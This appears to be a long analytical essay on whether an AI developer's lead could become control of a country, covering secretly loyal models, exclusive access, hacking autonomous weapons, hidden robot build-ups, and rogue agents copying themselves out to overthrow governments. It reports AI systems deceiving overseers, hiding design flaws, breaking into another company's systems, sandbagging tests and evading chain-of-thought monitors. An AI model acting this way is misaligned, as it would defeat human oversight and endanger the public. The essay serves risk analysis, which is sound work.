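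Hanson's objection is weaker against today's version of the scenario. The local explosion he criticised in his book *The Age of Em* begins with a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). The leading AI companies already have thousands of researchers and huge numbers of chips, so one of them would only have to stay ahead while its research accelerated.

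In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another argument against a sudden jump. People can usually build a worse version of something before the good one, and he thought a worse version of AGI would have almost as much impact. He therefore expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern. Some people pointed to humans' sudden advantage over chimpanzees as another, but Christiano thought the comparison weak because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make each model as useful as they can. If he was right, the leading developer's rivals and governments would already have powerful AI by the time anyone built a system that could overwhelm them.

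In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He claimed that during the last few centuries, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years might be enough. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to gain such an advantage.

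A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Similarly, if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as soon as it does.

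Kokotajlo now thought that a strong automatic force worked against any single project's advantage when progress was widely shared. But he still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think the same of a company.

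Kokotajlo's correction applies to the argument in Cotra's essay, which assumes that a gap of a few months stays about the same length while progress accelerates. This assumption is more plausible for automated research than for the research of 2019. If a company's own AI makes most of its discoveries and the company publishes few of them, less of its progress comes from public research. Rivals with nearly equal AI might soon make the same discoveries, but they would make them after that gap rather than at the same time.

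Cotra is also more concerned with whether anyone else's AI can protect people from the leader's than with how the leader compares with the world's total resources. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and companies already need AI to find and fix the software flaws that other AI can discover. If the leader's AI became too capable for any other system to check, Cotra writes, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". A rival that was well behind could therefore still be a useful check if its AI could detect and block what the leader's was doing, but nobody knows how large a gap would make that impossible.

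### How large are the gaps now?

The best-measured gap is between closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average. This gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.

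By these measures, the open-weight developers are nearly as close to the best models as the leading companies are to one another. No developer has a large lead in public models. If open-weight models stay this close, a company with a slightly better model cannot deny everyone else access to powerful AI.

An open-weight model can be dangerous even when it is some months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

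The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data by accident, so public scores may make a weaker model look closer to the best than it is. Tests also stop showing differences between models when several get nearly everything right.

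All of these figures compare models that outsiders can use. The gap between internal models also depends on how long each company waits before release. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model five months earlier and the other finished one month earlier. The public gap is zero, but the first company was four months ahead. A company that releases everything immediately may also appear to lead when a more cautious rival has a better unreleased model.

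Four months of secret research would matter only moderately at today's speed, but at ten times that speed it could hide what would now be 40 months of progress. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries early in the transition to faster research. Comparisons of public models would then mostly show how close the companies had been before research sped up.

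Equal scores also don't mean that two companies can make equal use of their models. One might be able to run ten times as many copies as the other. For designing weapons or searching for software flaws, the extra copies might matter more than a few points on a general index.

### What closes a lead?

A rival can get a new idea by discovering it or by learning it from the leader. If it learns most of the leader's ideas within two months, it will never be much more than two months behind, even if it would have needed a year to discover them itself. But when research is ten times as fast, two months produce as much progress as 20 months do today. Ideas would have to leak ten times as fast to keep the gap in ability from growing.

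Kokotajlo doubted that leaks would stop one AI developer from pulling far ahead. Spies and disgruntled employees would still be human, and companies would still use much the same buildings and networks. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it was trying to seal off a whole economy for decades. An AI company would have to protect far fewer secrets for a much shorter time. When Hanson suggested that the world might notice a two-year foom after one year and destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years was difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

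At present, staff who change employers can save a rival months of effort without copying any files, because they know which methods worked and which experiments failed. Rivals would probably learn less from these hires if AI did most of the research. Employees might know that a new model was better without understanding why, especially if thousands of small changes had contributed to the improvement. Published papers help every developer at once, but a company can stop publishing at any time.

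Rivals can also learn from a released model by sending it large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, which is often called distillation. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it is hard to prevent completely because ordinary customers also send many questions and keep the answers. Distillation doesn't work on a model that only the company's own staff can use, so a company can protect its lead by keeping a model internal, but it gives up the money it could have made from selling it.

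The lost revenue may deter a company from hoarding its best work. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought it would not, because DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. The leading developers now spend far more than that on chips and data centres. A company could also keep its newest model for research and still earn money from an older one, as long as the older one remained competitive.

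A rival would close the gap most suddenly by stealing the model's parameters. It would immediately have the same model as the leader and could start using it for research, but it would not necessarily have the leader's chips, training data or knowledge of how to build the next model. If the leader's research was moving at ten times today's speed and the rival's at only five times, the rival would be 5 months of today's progress behind after one month, and 15 months behind after three. A single theft could give the rival its own surge in research, but the rival would need enough computing power to keep up.

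### What widens it?

Compute is probably the hardest advantage for rivals to copy. A company with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas. Rivals can get good ideas from a file or from an employee who remembers them, but new data centres take much longer to build than the few months in question. The compute advantage matters most if extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. That shortage would also slow the leader, so it could make a runaway lead less likely while still keeping poorer rivals from catching up.

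Success also attracts investors, skilled staff and customers. Feedback from users might be especially valuable. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using this feedback directly in reinforcement learning. Developers of open models often cannot see how well their models perform, because other people download and run them. A company that kept its best model internal would give up some of this advantage, though it could still learn from how customers used its older models.

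A leader can also slow its rivals down. According to Kokotajlo, one way large companies protect their position is by lobbying for regulations that new competitors would struggle to meet. A company with a large enough lead in hacking might try to sabotage a competitor's training runs. That would be illegal and might expose the whole plan, but it could extend a lead from three months to six when three would not have been enough.

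The rivals might pool their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than refusing to trade with the leader, because AI progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. That problem might matter less if AI did most of the research and companies could share models and files. They would still have to trust one another with their most valuable secrets, and agree to do so before the leader was too far ahead to catch. If they succeeded, the combined project might gain a dangerous lead of its own.

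A government could create a larger gap by combining several developers into one national project. It could give the project most of the country's AI chips, forbid staff to publish or move abroad, and leave no comparable domestic competitor. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch called partial or full nationalisation a much more likely outcome than a private company overpowering the state. Company leaders would find it harder to hide such a project from the government, but the officials and engineers who controlled it would have fewer capable rivals outside it to check them.

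## How could a lead in AI be turned into control of a country?

Seizing a country has always taken a lot of help. Some soldiers have to occupy the government buildings while the rest stay in their barracks. Afterwards, civil servants, engineers and tax collectors have to keep coming to work. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough. But they were enough only when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

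Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer tempted to join a plot has to guess what everyone else will do, and the safest guess is that they will refuse. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won, which is one reason they often target television stations.

AI labour could make most of these helpers unnecessary. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, each working about five times as many hours as a person, if the AI needed no more computation than a human brain, which is a demanding condition. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could support 20 million automated workers, given a good enough model, which is still roughly ten times the size of the US armed forces. These workers could plan and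 coordinate a coup, and with enough robots they could carry it out. They would also weaken resistance afterwards, since a general strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could even use them to replace the allies who had helped him.

In the most direct route Forethought describes, a head of state insists that the military's AI obey him personally. A company's leaders have no authority to demand that, so they would have to supply the state with AI that secretly served them, use their better AI to outmanoeuvre or hack the state, or build their own force.

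### Secret loyalties

Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy: it may do very good work for the institution that uses it while quietly advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive could start by replacing most of the company's researchers with AI that openly follows his instructions. He could then order that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the company's AI would design or run systems for the government and the armed forces. The chief executive might have given the order for secret loyalty years before the armed forces began to test those systems.

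Even without weapons, AI systems secretly loyal to a company's leader could help him by deliberately doing slightly worse work for everyone else, or by giving his opponents slightly bad advice at important moments. Even if the company released its best model to the whole world, only its leader would get the full benefit.

This route works only if developers can give an AI lasting goals, few people see them do it, and the state then gives the AI real authority. Secrecy would be difficult at present. Forethought says that training a model to deceive its users takes a great deal of technical work, and that the resulting deception is crude and easy to discover. A plotter would also need engineers, who might reveal the plan. The risk of a leak falls as AI takes over the engineering, and by Anthropic's own estimate AI already led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August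 2026. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should also improve, though outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit.

Copies of one compromised model could supply an entire workforce for such a plot, but relying on them would also make the plot easier to detect. All the copies would share the same disposition, so if one gave itself away in front of a witness, the rest would come under suspicion. An investigator can also test the model in a million different situations, which nobody can do with a human spy.

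A state could limit the damage by buying from several companies, so that one disloyal supplier would control only part of its forces. Forethought worries that a company with a large lead would become the main supplier anyway, and would be the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its own products. Controlling part of the forces might also be enough to seize power, since a few battalions have been enough in the past.

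### Exclusive access

Company leaders might not need to hide anything inside their AI if nobody else had AI as good. Many employees can use their company's strongest models, but Forethought expects access to narrow as companies restrict the most dangerous abilities and as AI takes over the research, so that most employees no longer need the best models for their jobs. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored access for himself, perhaps on the grounds that it made him more productive, and assign a large share of the company's compute to his own projects. He would then have the equivalent of an enormous private staff of strategists, lawyers and hackers who would not resign in protest.

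The strategists would be most useful to someone who already held public office. A president with their help could win elections by large margins, find gaps in the constitution and remove checks on his power one at a time. A chief executive holds no public office, so he would need to work through a politician. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges ranks an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two most likely ways for a small group to gain control of humanity's future. (The other is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI.) The politician would contribute legal authority and command of the armed forces, which the company lacks. A takeover by such an alliance would not be the work of a developer alone, and the company might be the junior partner.

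Hackers could attack the state's forces more directly. If an army had replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous drones and robots, someone with a large enough lead in hacking could disable some of these machines and take control of others. One company's AI might have designed most of them in a hurry, reusing the same software, in which case a few flaws could compromise the majority at once. Forethought accepts that today's military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for this to work.

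In another of Forethought's examples, the plotters use hacking to influence soldiers instead of replacing them with robots. Most of a country's military personnel have come to rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it and make every copy tell its user, at the same moment, that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. These plotters can also send troops to occupy the key buildings, whereas a chief executive would have to find officers willing to do that for him. The plan would fail if enough commanders trusted a phone call to a colleague more than the AI.

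### A hidden build-up of force

A company could hack the state's weapons or make them disloyal only after the state had deployed them, but it could build its own force without waiting. Private armies have always been slow to build and hard to hide because they need so many people. Forethought argues that AI could make them faster to build and easier to hide. AI could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could do the manufacturing with no workers there to report it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would still have to improve a great deal to match people at every task.

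Forethought's example of a takeover is only partly secret. A company automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work. It takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds vast numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break the company up. Only then does the chief executive order the robots to make an army of small drones. Anyone could have seen the factories, but there may have been no plan to seize power for anyone to discover until the government acted.

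The speed of this route depends on how quickly an industrial base can grow, which may depend little on how quickly AI software improves. Suppose a company starts with 10,000 robots and uses them to build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need. It must double the number about ten times to reach 10 million, which takes about ten years if each doubling takes a year, or ten months if each takes a month. Better designs could shorten the doubling time, but the company would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive and concrete to set.

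A coup might need far fewer than 10 million robots, and a small force would be much easier to hide. But a small force could win only by surprise, and it would then have to keep control of a country whose army was still intact. A force large enough to defeat that army openly would need an industrial base that would be very hard to hide from satellites, tax inspectors and electricity companies.

### A chief executive's takeover, step by step

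The AI Futures Project's story about OpenBrain combines secret loyalties with exclusive access. It assumes that developers can set an AI's goals but nobody can reliably check them, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes. The AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how dubious the last assumption is. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by only three to six months, but research in the story moves so fast that this amounts to a large gap in ability.

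By the end of August 2027, the company's AI secretly serves the chief executive. The rest of the story is about how he goes from controlling a company to controlling a country.

The president's new oversight committee is the first obstacle. Several of its members have large egos and consider taking more control of the AI for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028, the AI and the committee persuade the government to combine all American AI computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The president does this under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The public hears that the project is a partnership of equals, and the heads of the rival companies think they share power, but OpenBrain's AI now runs in all of their data centres.

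During late 2028, the AI spreads through the economy and the government. The armed forces are reluctant to put it directly into weapons, so they ask it to design simpler AI, and it hides weaknesses in the designs that the Pentagon fails to find. It also writes the code behind most social media sites and promotes flattering stories about the chief executive. It advises nearly every ambitious person in the country, but it gives him and his allies better advice than it gives his rivals. One of those allies wins the presidential election and makes the chief executive a special adviser.

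He could now use the weapons to stage a coup, but he has no reason to. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people one at a time. Eventually Chinese diplomats negotiate with him and then hold a ceremonial meeting with the president. The country stays peaceful and grows richer, although AI Futures Project warns that such a dictatorship could go much worse.

After the secret retraining, more than a year passes before the chief executive gains any control over the country's weapons, and longer before he dominates its government. AI Futures Project nonetheless says that he is already in "an essentially winning position" in August 2027. That is true only if the state goes on to adopt the AI almost regardless of any suspicions about it. In the story, the race with China makes using anything less than the most powerful AI available unthinkable. If the president had insisted on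 a second supplier for the armed forces, or a less friendly candidate had won in 2028, the secretly retrained AI would have had much less power to use on the chief executive's behalf.

AI Futures Project could answer that an AI with superhuman skill at persuasion would have prevented both. The plot depends heavily on that skill, because at nearly every stage somebody has the legal authority to stop the chief executive but chooses not to. But persuasion would probably be among the slowest abilities to improve in an intelligence explosion.

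AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive might also take control without keeping the AI's goals secret. He might shape the written rules that the AI follows, leaving it vague whom the AI should ultimately obey. Some employees would notice, but they might be loyal to him or feel powerless to object.

### When the AI acts for itself

The best-known recent account of an AI-led takeover comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued in 2018 that AI was unlikely to advance in a sudden jump. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". In his account, even a US president who wanted to stop such systems would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

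In November 2026, Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a serious risk of this within six to twelve months (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The short-term danger that worried him most was the automation of AI development itself (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

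Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario that Christiano described:

1. AI agents working inside a company go rogue as a group and gain effective control of it.
2. They copy themselves to computers outside the company.
3. Billions of copies, all with superhuman abilities, take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet.
4. They overthrow the US government.

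Häggström compares the beginning to a far larger version of an earlier incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The whole sequence in Christiano's scenario might last only months because the AI agents take what they need, whereas OpenBrain's chief executive has to wait for the government to adopt his AI. But it can be completely secret only at the start, because people would notice billions of AI agents taking over the internet. Christiano does not think that noticing would be enough. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports one of his Hinton Lectures, in which he said that such an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the culprit was the AI, a government abusing AI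 or a technology company. Outsiders would know that something was wrong, but the takeover would still be covert in the sense that they would not understand it in time to resist together.

Cotra describes a slower version in which the AI does wait. Rogue agents gradually gain control of the company's operations and of the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend entirely on those models. Cotra also suggests that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might both be misaligned and cooperate to disempower the two governments, even if the systems had different goals.

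### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change the world around it. A model might know everything about commanding an army but have no power over one until people connected the two. On this view, the scenarios above describe what an AI could do if it were in charge without adequately explaining how it would come to be in charge.

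Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, explains how wide that gap is in the US military. The military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is under guard, off the internet and operated by people. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The drones the military now calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, not the most capable general models. Someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

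Forethought agrees with much of this as a description of the present but disagrees about how fast it will change. It expects AI to advance military technology so quickly that armed forces will have to automate or fall behind their enemies, and it thinks officials will find it easy to dismiss warnings about coups as speculative. Steckler replies that the military has been slow to replace old technology. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the system that controlled American nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

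The floppy disks are weak evidence, because better disks would not have helped an enemy win a war. The cavalry is a better example, since tanks were already winning battles elsewhere. But both sides may be paying too much attention to weapons. An army can give every officer an AI adviser without replacing its tanks, and the plotters in Forethought's story about false news of a successful coup need only an adviser. Armies could adopt AI advisers much faster than Steckler's examples suggest.

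An attacker might also defeat an army without attacking its helicopters. The crews need fuel, food, pay and orders they believe are genuine, and much of that depends on civilian networks. Steckler recognises that an AI might try to threaten or persuade leaders into telling their forces to stand down. This would be the natural last step in Christiano's scenario. It would require an AI extremely good at dealing with people it had never met, and Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing. If he is wrong, the scenario probably ends in enormous disruption rather than a change of government.

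Steckler's broader argument is that a takeover would require several unlikely things to happen together. He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. This is a good argument against any single detailed scenario, but a weaker one against the danger as a whole, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed. If three routes each had a 10% chance of being open, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one was open. The chances are not in fact independent, because a huge lead in AI would help with every route and a frightened government could block several at once. Steckler is relying on the government response, since the physical obstacles take time to overcome and the world is becoming more alert to the danger in the meantime.

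Unlike any company, a government has police and soldiers. If it feels threatened by an AI developer, it can arrest the chief executive and cut off electricity to the company's data centres. Torges considers company leaders less dangerous than heads of government mainly for this reason.

Governments have these powers today, but they also have to decide to use them. The officials who supervise OpenBrain's chief executive take advice from his AI. In Christiano's scenario, the authorities would have to act while the public argued about who was to blame. If, as in Cotra's argument about dependence, no other AI could protect the country's networks from attack, switching off the company's AI would leave the country defenceless, so the government might hesitate to raid the company. The state would formally keep its monopoly on force, but the company could make using it very damaging to the country.

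### Can it be both fast and secret?

Each of these routes has a part that could be quick and hidden and another part that is slow, visible or both.

| Route | What could be quick and hidden | What is slow or visible |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalties | Changing the AI's goals, which takes about two months in the OpenBrain story | The state's adoption of the AI, which takes years and happens largely in public |
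| Hacking autonomous weapons | Finding the flaws and choosing the moment to attack | The armed forces' earlier decision to deploy such weapons widely |
| Political strategy | Planning, private advice and tailored messages | Elections, appointments and new laws |
| Building a private force | Switching factories from ordinary goods to weapons | Building the factories |
| Rogue AI agents | Gaining control of the company | Taking over the internet, which is quick but hard to miss |

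A company that started today would largely have to choose between speed and secrecy. It could change its models in secret, but people still operate nearly all of the state's weapons and make nearly all of its important decisions. The company would have to wait for that to change or act openly. A possible exception is an AI so far beyond human ability that it could take control by persuading or deceiving the people who still ran the state's institutions. Nobody can rule this out, but the argument for it relies on how large the gap in ability might become, not on a specific mechanism.

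The trade-off would weaken as governments adopted more AI. They will buy AI advisers and autonomous weapons for ordinary reasons, without any plotter arranging it, and each purchase will probably look sensible by itself. Once a state depended on these systems, someone with secret control over them, or a large lead in hacking, might be able to take over in days rather than years. The warning signs would have been the earlier purchases, which nobody had thought of as part of a plot.

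## How much can outsiders learn about unreleased models?

Outsiders now usually learn within weeks or months that a company has a stronger model than the ones it sells. They get a rough idea of how strong it is, often late. They know very little about what staff are doing with it beyond what the company tells them, and that is the most important secret in a takeover. In the OpenBrain story, the White House already knows that the company's AI is improving alarmingly fast, but the chief executive hides his order to retrain it.

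### How long do models stay internal?

AI companies publish a "system card" with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is unusually helpful because it gives the date internal use began. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave the model only to selected partners for cyber defence.

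Other dates have to be inferred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no start date in its section on internal deployment, but it reports that OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Soon afterwards, the company decided that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability, and it paused work that did not meet the new controls. Astra was therefore probably running inside OpenAI by August. The public heard that it was coming a few days before the launch on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

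gw worked backwards from the labels on OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss, which suggest that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, or another model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put the model five or six months after Spud, which OpenAI finished in about March. Customers had Astra by 17 November, when Willison (2026) described mixed reactions to it. At least one outside reviewer had tried it before release and sent OpenAI a letter of feedback.

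| Model | First internal use or public hint | Announcement | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Withheld for months |
| GPT-5 | Before August 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None (selected partners only) |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with extra safeguards |
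| GPT-6 Astra | Probably by August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, to paying users |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About August or September 2026, if gw is right | By 17 November 2026 | By 17 November 2026 |
| Research version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | November 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 |

These gaps are not long by past standards. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished pretraining the model in August 2022. But even when the gap is short, an unreleased model can be much more capable than the public ones. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a bigger jump than most of its earlier releases. The most capable model in Anthropic's February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who read the report that spring would have had an outdated idea of what the company's staff were using. The public got a model of the same class in June, 15 weeks after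 the staff did.

AI companies might soon keep their best models unreleased indefinitely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November (Mills, 2026), described a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Some insiders saw this as a way to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that it would also leave society less able to understand AI and react to it. It cites the scenario AI 2027, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see an intelligence explosion happening, while the public uses models that are months out of date.

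### Signs that a stronger model exists

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release the model for months. This was an early example of a company publicizing a model that customers couldn't use. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, argued that this was becoming normal and that companies increasingly kept their most capable systems internal. It warned that the public might never get some important systems.

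Later results are far more impressive. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has helped prove results on hundreds of other problems.

A proof is unusually good evidence about a hidden model because outsiders can check it without trusting the company. They can conclude that Anthropic has a system capable of original mathematics at the highest level without having to believe its benchmark scores.

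But companies publish proofs only because they want the attention. Proving a famous theorem attracts staff, customers and investors, and Anthropic was selling its shares to the public this autumn. A company that planned to use its best model against the state could leave its proofs unpublished. It would lose some prestige, but that seems unlikely to deter it.

A developer would have more trouble keeping its staff quiet. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that such models existed. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements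 that could slow releases.

The number of sources makes the basic claim hard to doubt, but their other claims are less certain. People frightened by a model are more likely than colleagues who find it unremarkable to call a reporter, and "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or something much larger. Many employees could also still use or discuss these models when the report came out. If access narrowed to a small group, as Forethought expects, fewer people would be able to talk.

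In the same week, OpenAI confirmed that it had an unreleased model when Pachocki published a chart of pretraining loss on 22 November that included an unnamed internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left this model out when they fitted their trend. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called the chart "great and rare transparency". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

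*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki and remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve twelve days after OpenAI's post. This suggests that one company's openness can put some pressure on another, but the pressure was weak and slow to start. The acceleration that alarmed people in November had begun in about February, so OpenAI could watch it for nine months before outsiders saw the data.

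### How strong is it?

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the pace of progress inside a company from its public models, with a delay. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses scores from models that anyone can test. Outsiders could see it without Anthropic's internal data. This works as long as a company keeps releasing models close to its best. If it held back its strongest ones, the public trend would bend downwards, and outsiders might conclude that progress had slowed.

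Outsiders can learn more from the loss figures because they include a model that nobody outside can use. OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. An outsider who knew the loss of OpenAI's newest model could therefore roughly guess what it can do.

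The guess would be rough. OpenAI measured loss on a private sample of its own code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement or test a rival's model on the same text. The figure also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss, they would have a reason to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which would make the published number less informative just as people came to rely on it.

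METR, which has had a closer look at Anthropic, published a chart of how the company's models score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, including unreleased ones under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) complained that METR could share almost none of the data behind the chart, so outsiders had to guess which models these were. dprkay noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and took them to be earlier versions from the same training. They differed from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay identified another as a Mythos model, mostly from its timing and high score. Readers could learn a fair amount about the trend this way, but they had to trust that METR had plotted the points correctly.

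Even after a model is released, not everyone can measure what it can do. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or frontier AI development, Anthropic's filters block the model from answering. In the company's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic has good reasons for this, including a wish not to speed up less careful competitors. But ordinary customers therefore cannot test how well the model does frontier AI development, the work that could start an intelligence explosion.

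Most outsiders depend on Anthropic and the few testers it lets in for information about its unreleased models. The company reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones, and METR's tests supported this. That is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but outsiders can test models only if the companies agree. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described short testing windows and limited access, and quoted a researcher who said that testers had to stay on the companies' "good side". Testers who publish an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model.

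Even Anthropic's own tests are becoming less informative. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the tests with clear right answers, so Anthropic had to rely more on whether progress was above trend and on staff reports about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It calls the trend data very noisy and the staff reports subjective. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have made it underestimate what the model could do. The card therefore gave outsiders a judgment that Anthropic held with less confidence than for any earlier model.

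### When test scores are too low

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, it managed to do so. Astra could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there.

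OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. This is a good reason not to assume that Astra is sandbagging for its own purposes. It is less reassuring about a takeover by the company's leaders, because someone at the company might give the model that instruction before an outside test, and the tester would see a mediocre score and a plausible chain of thought.

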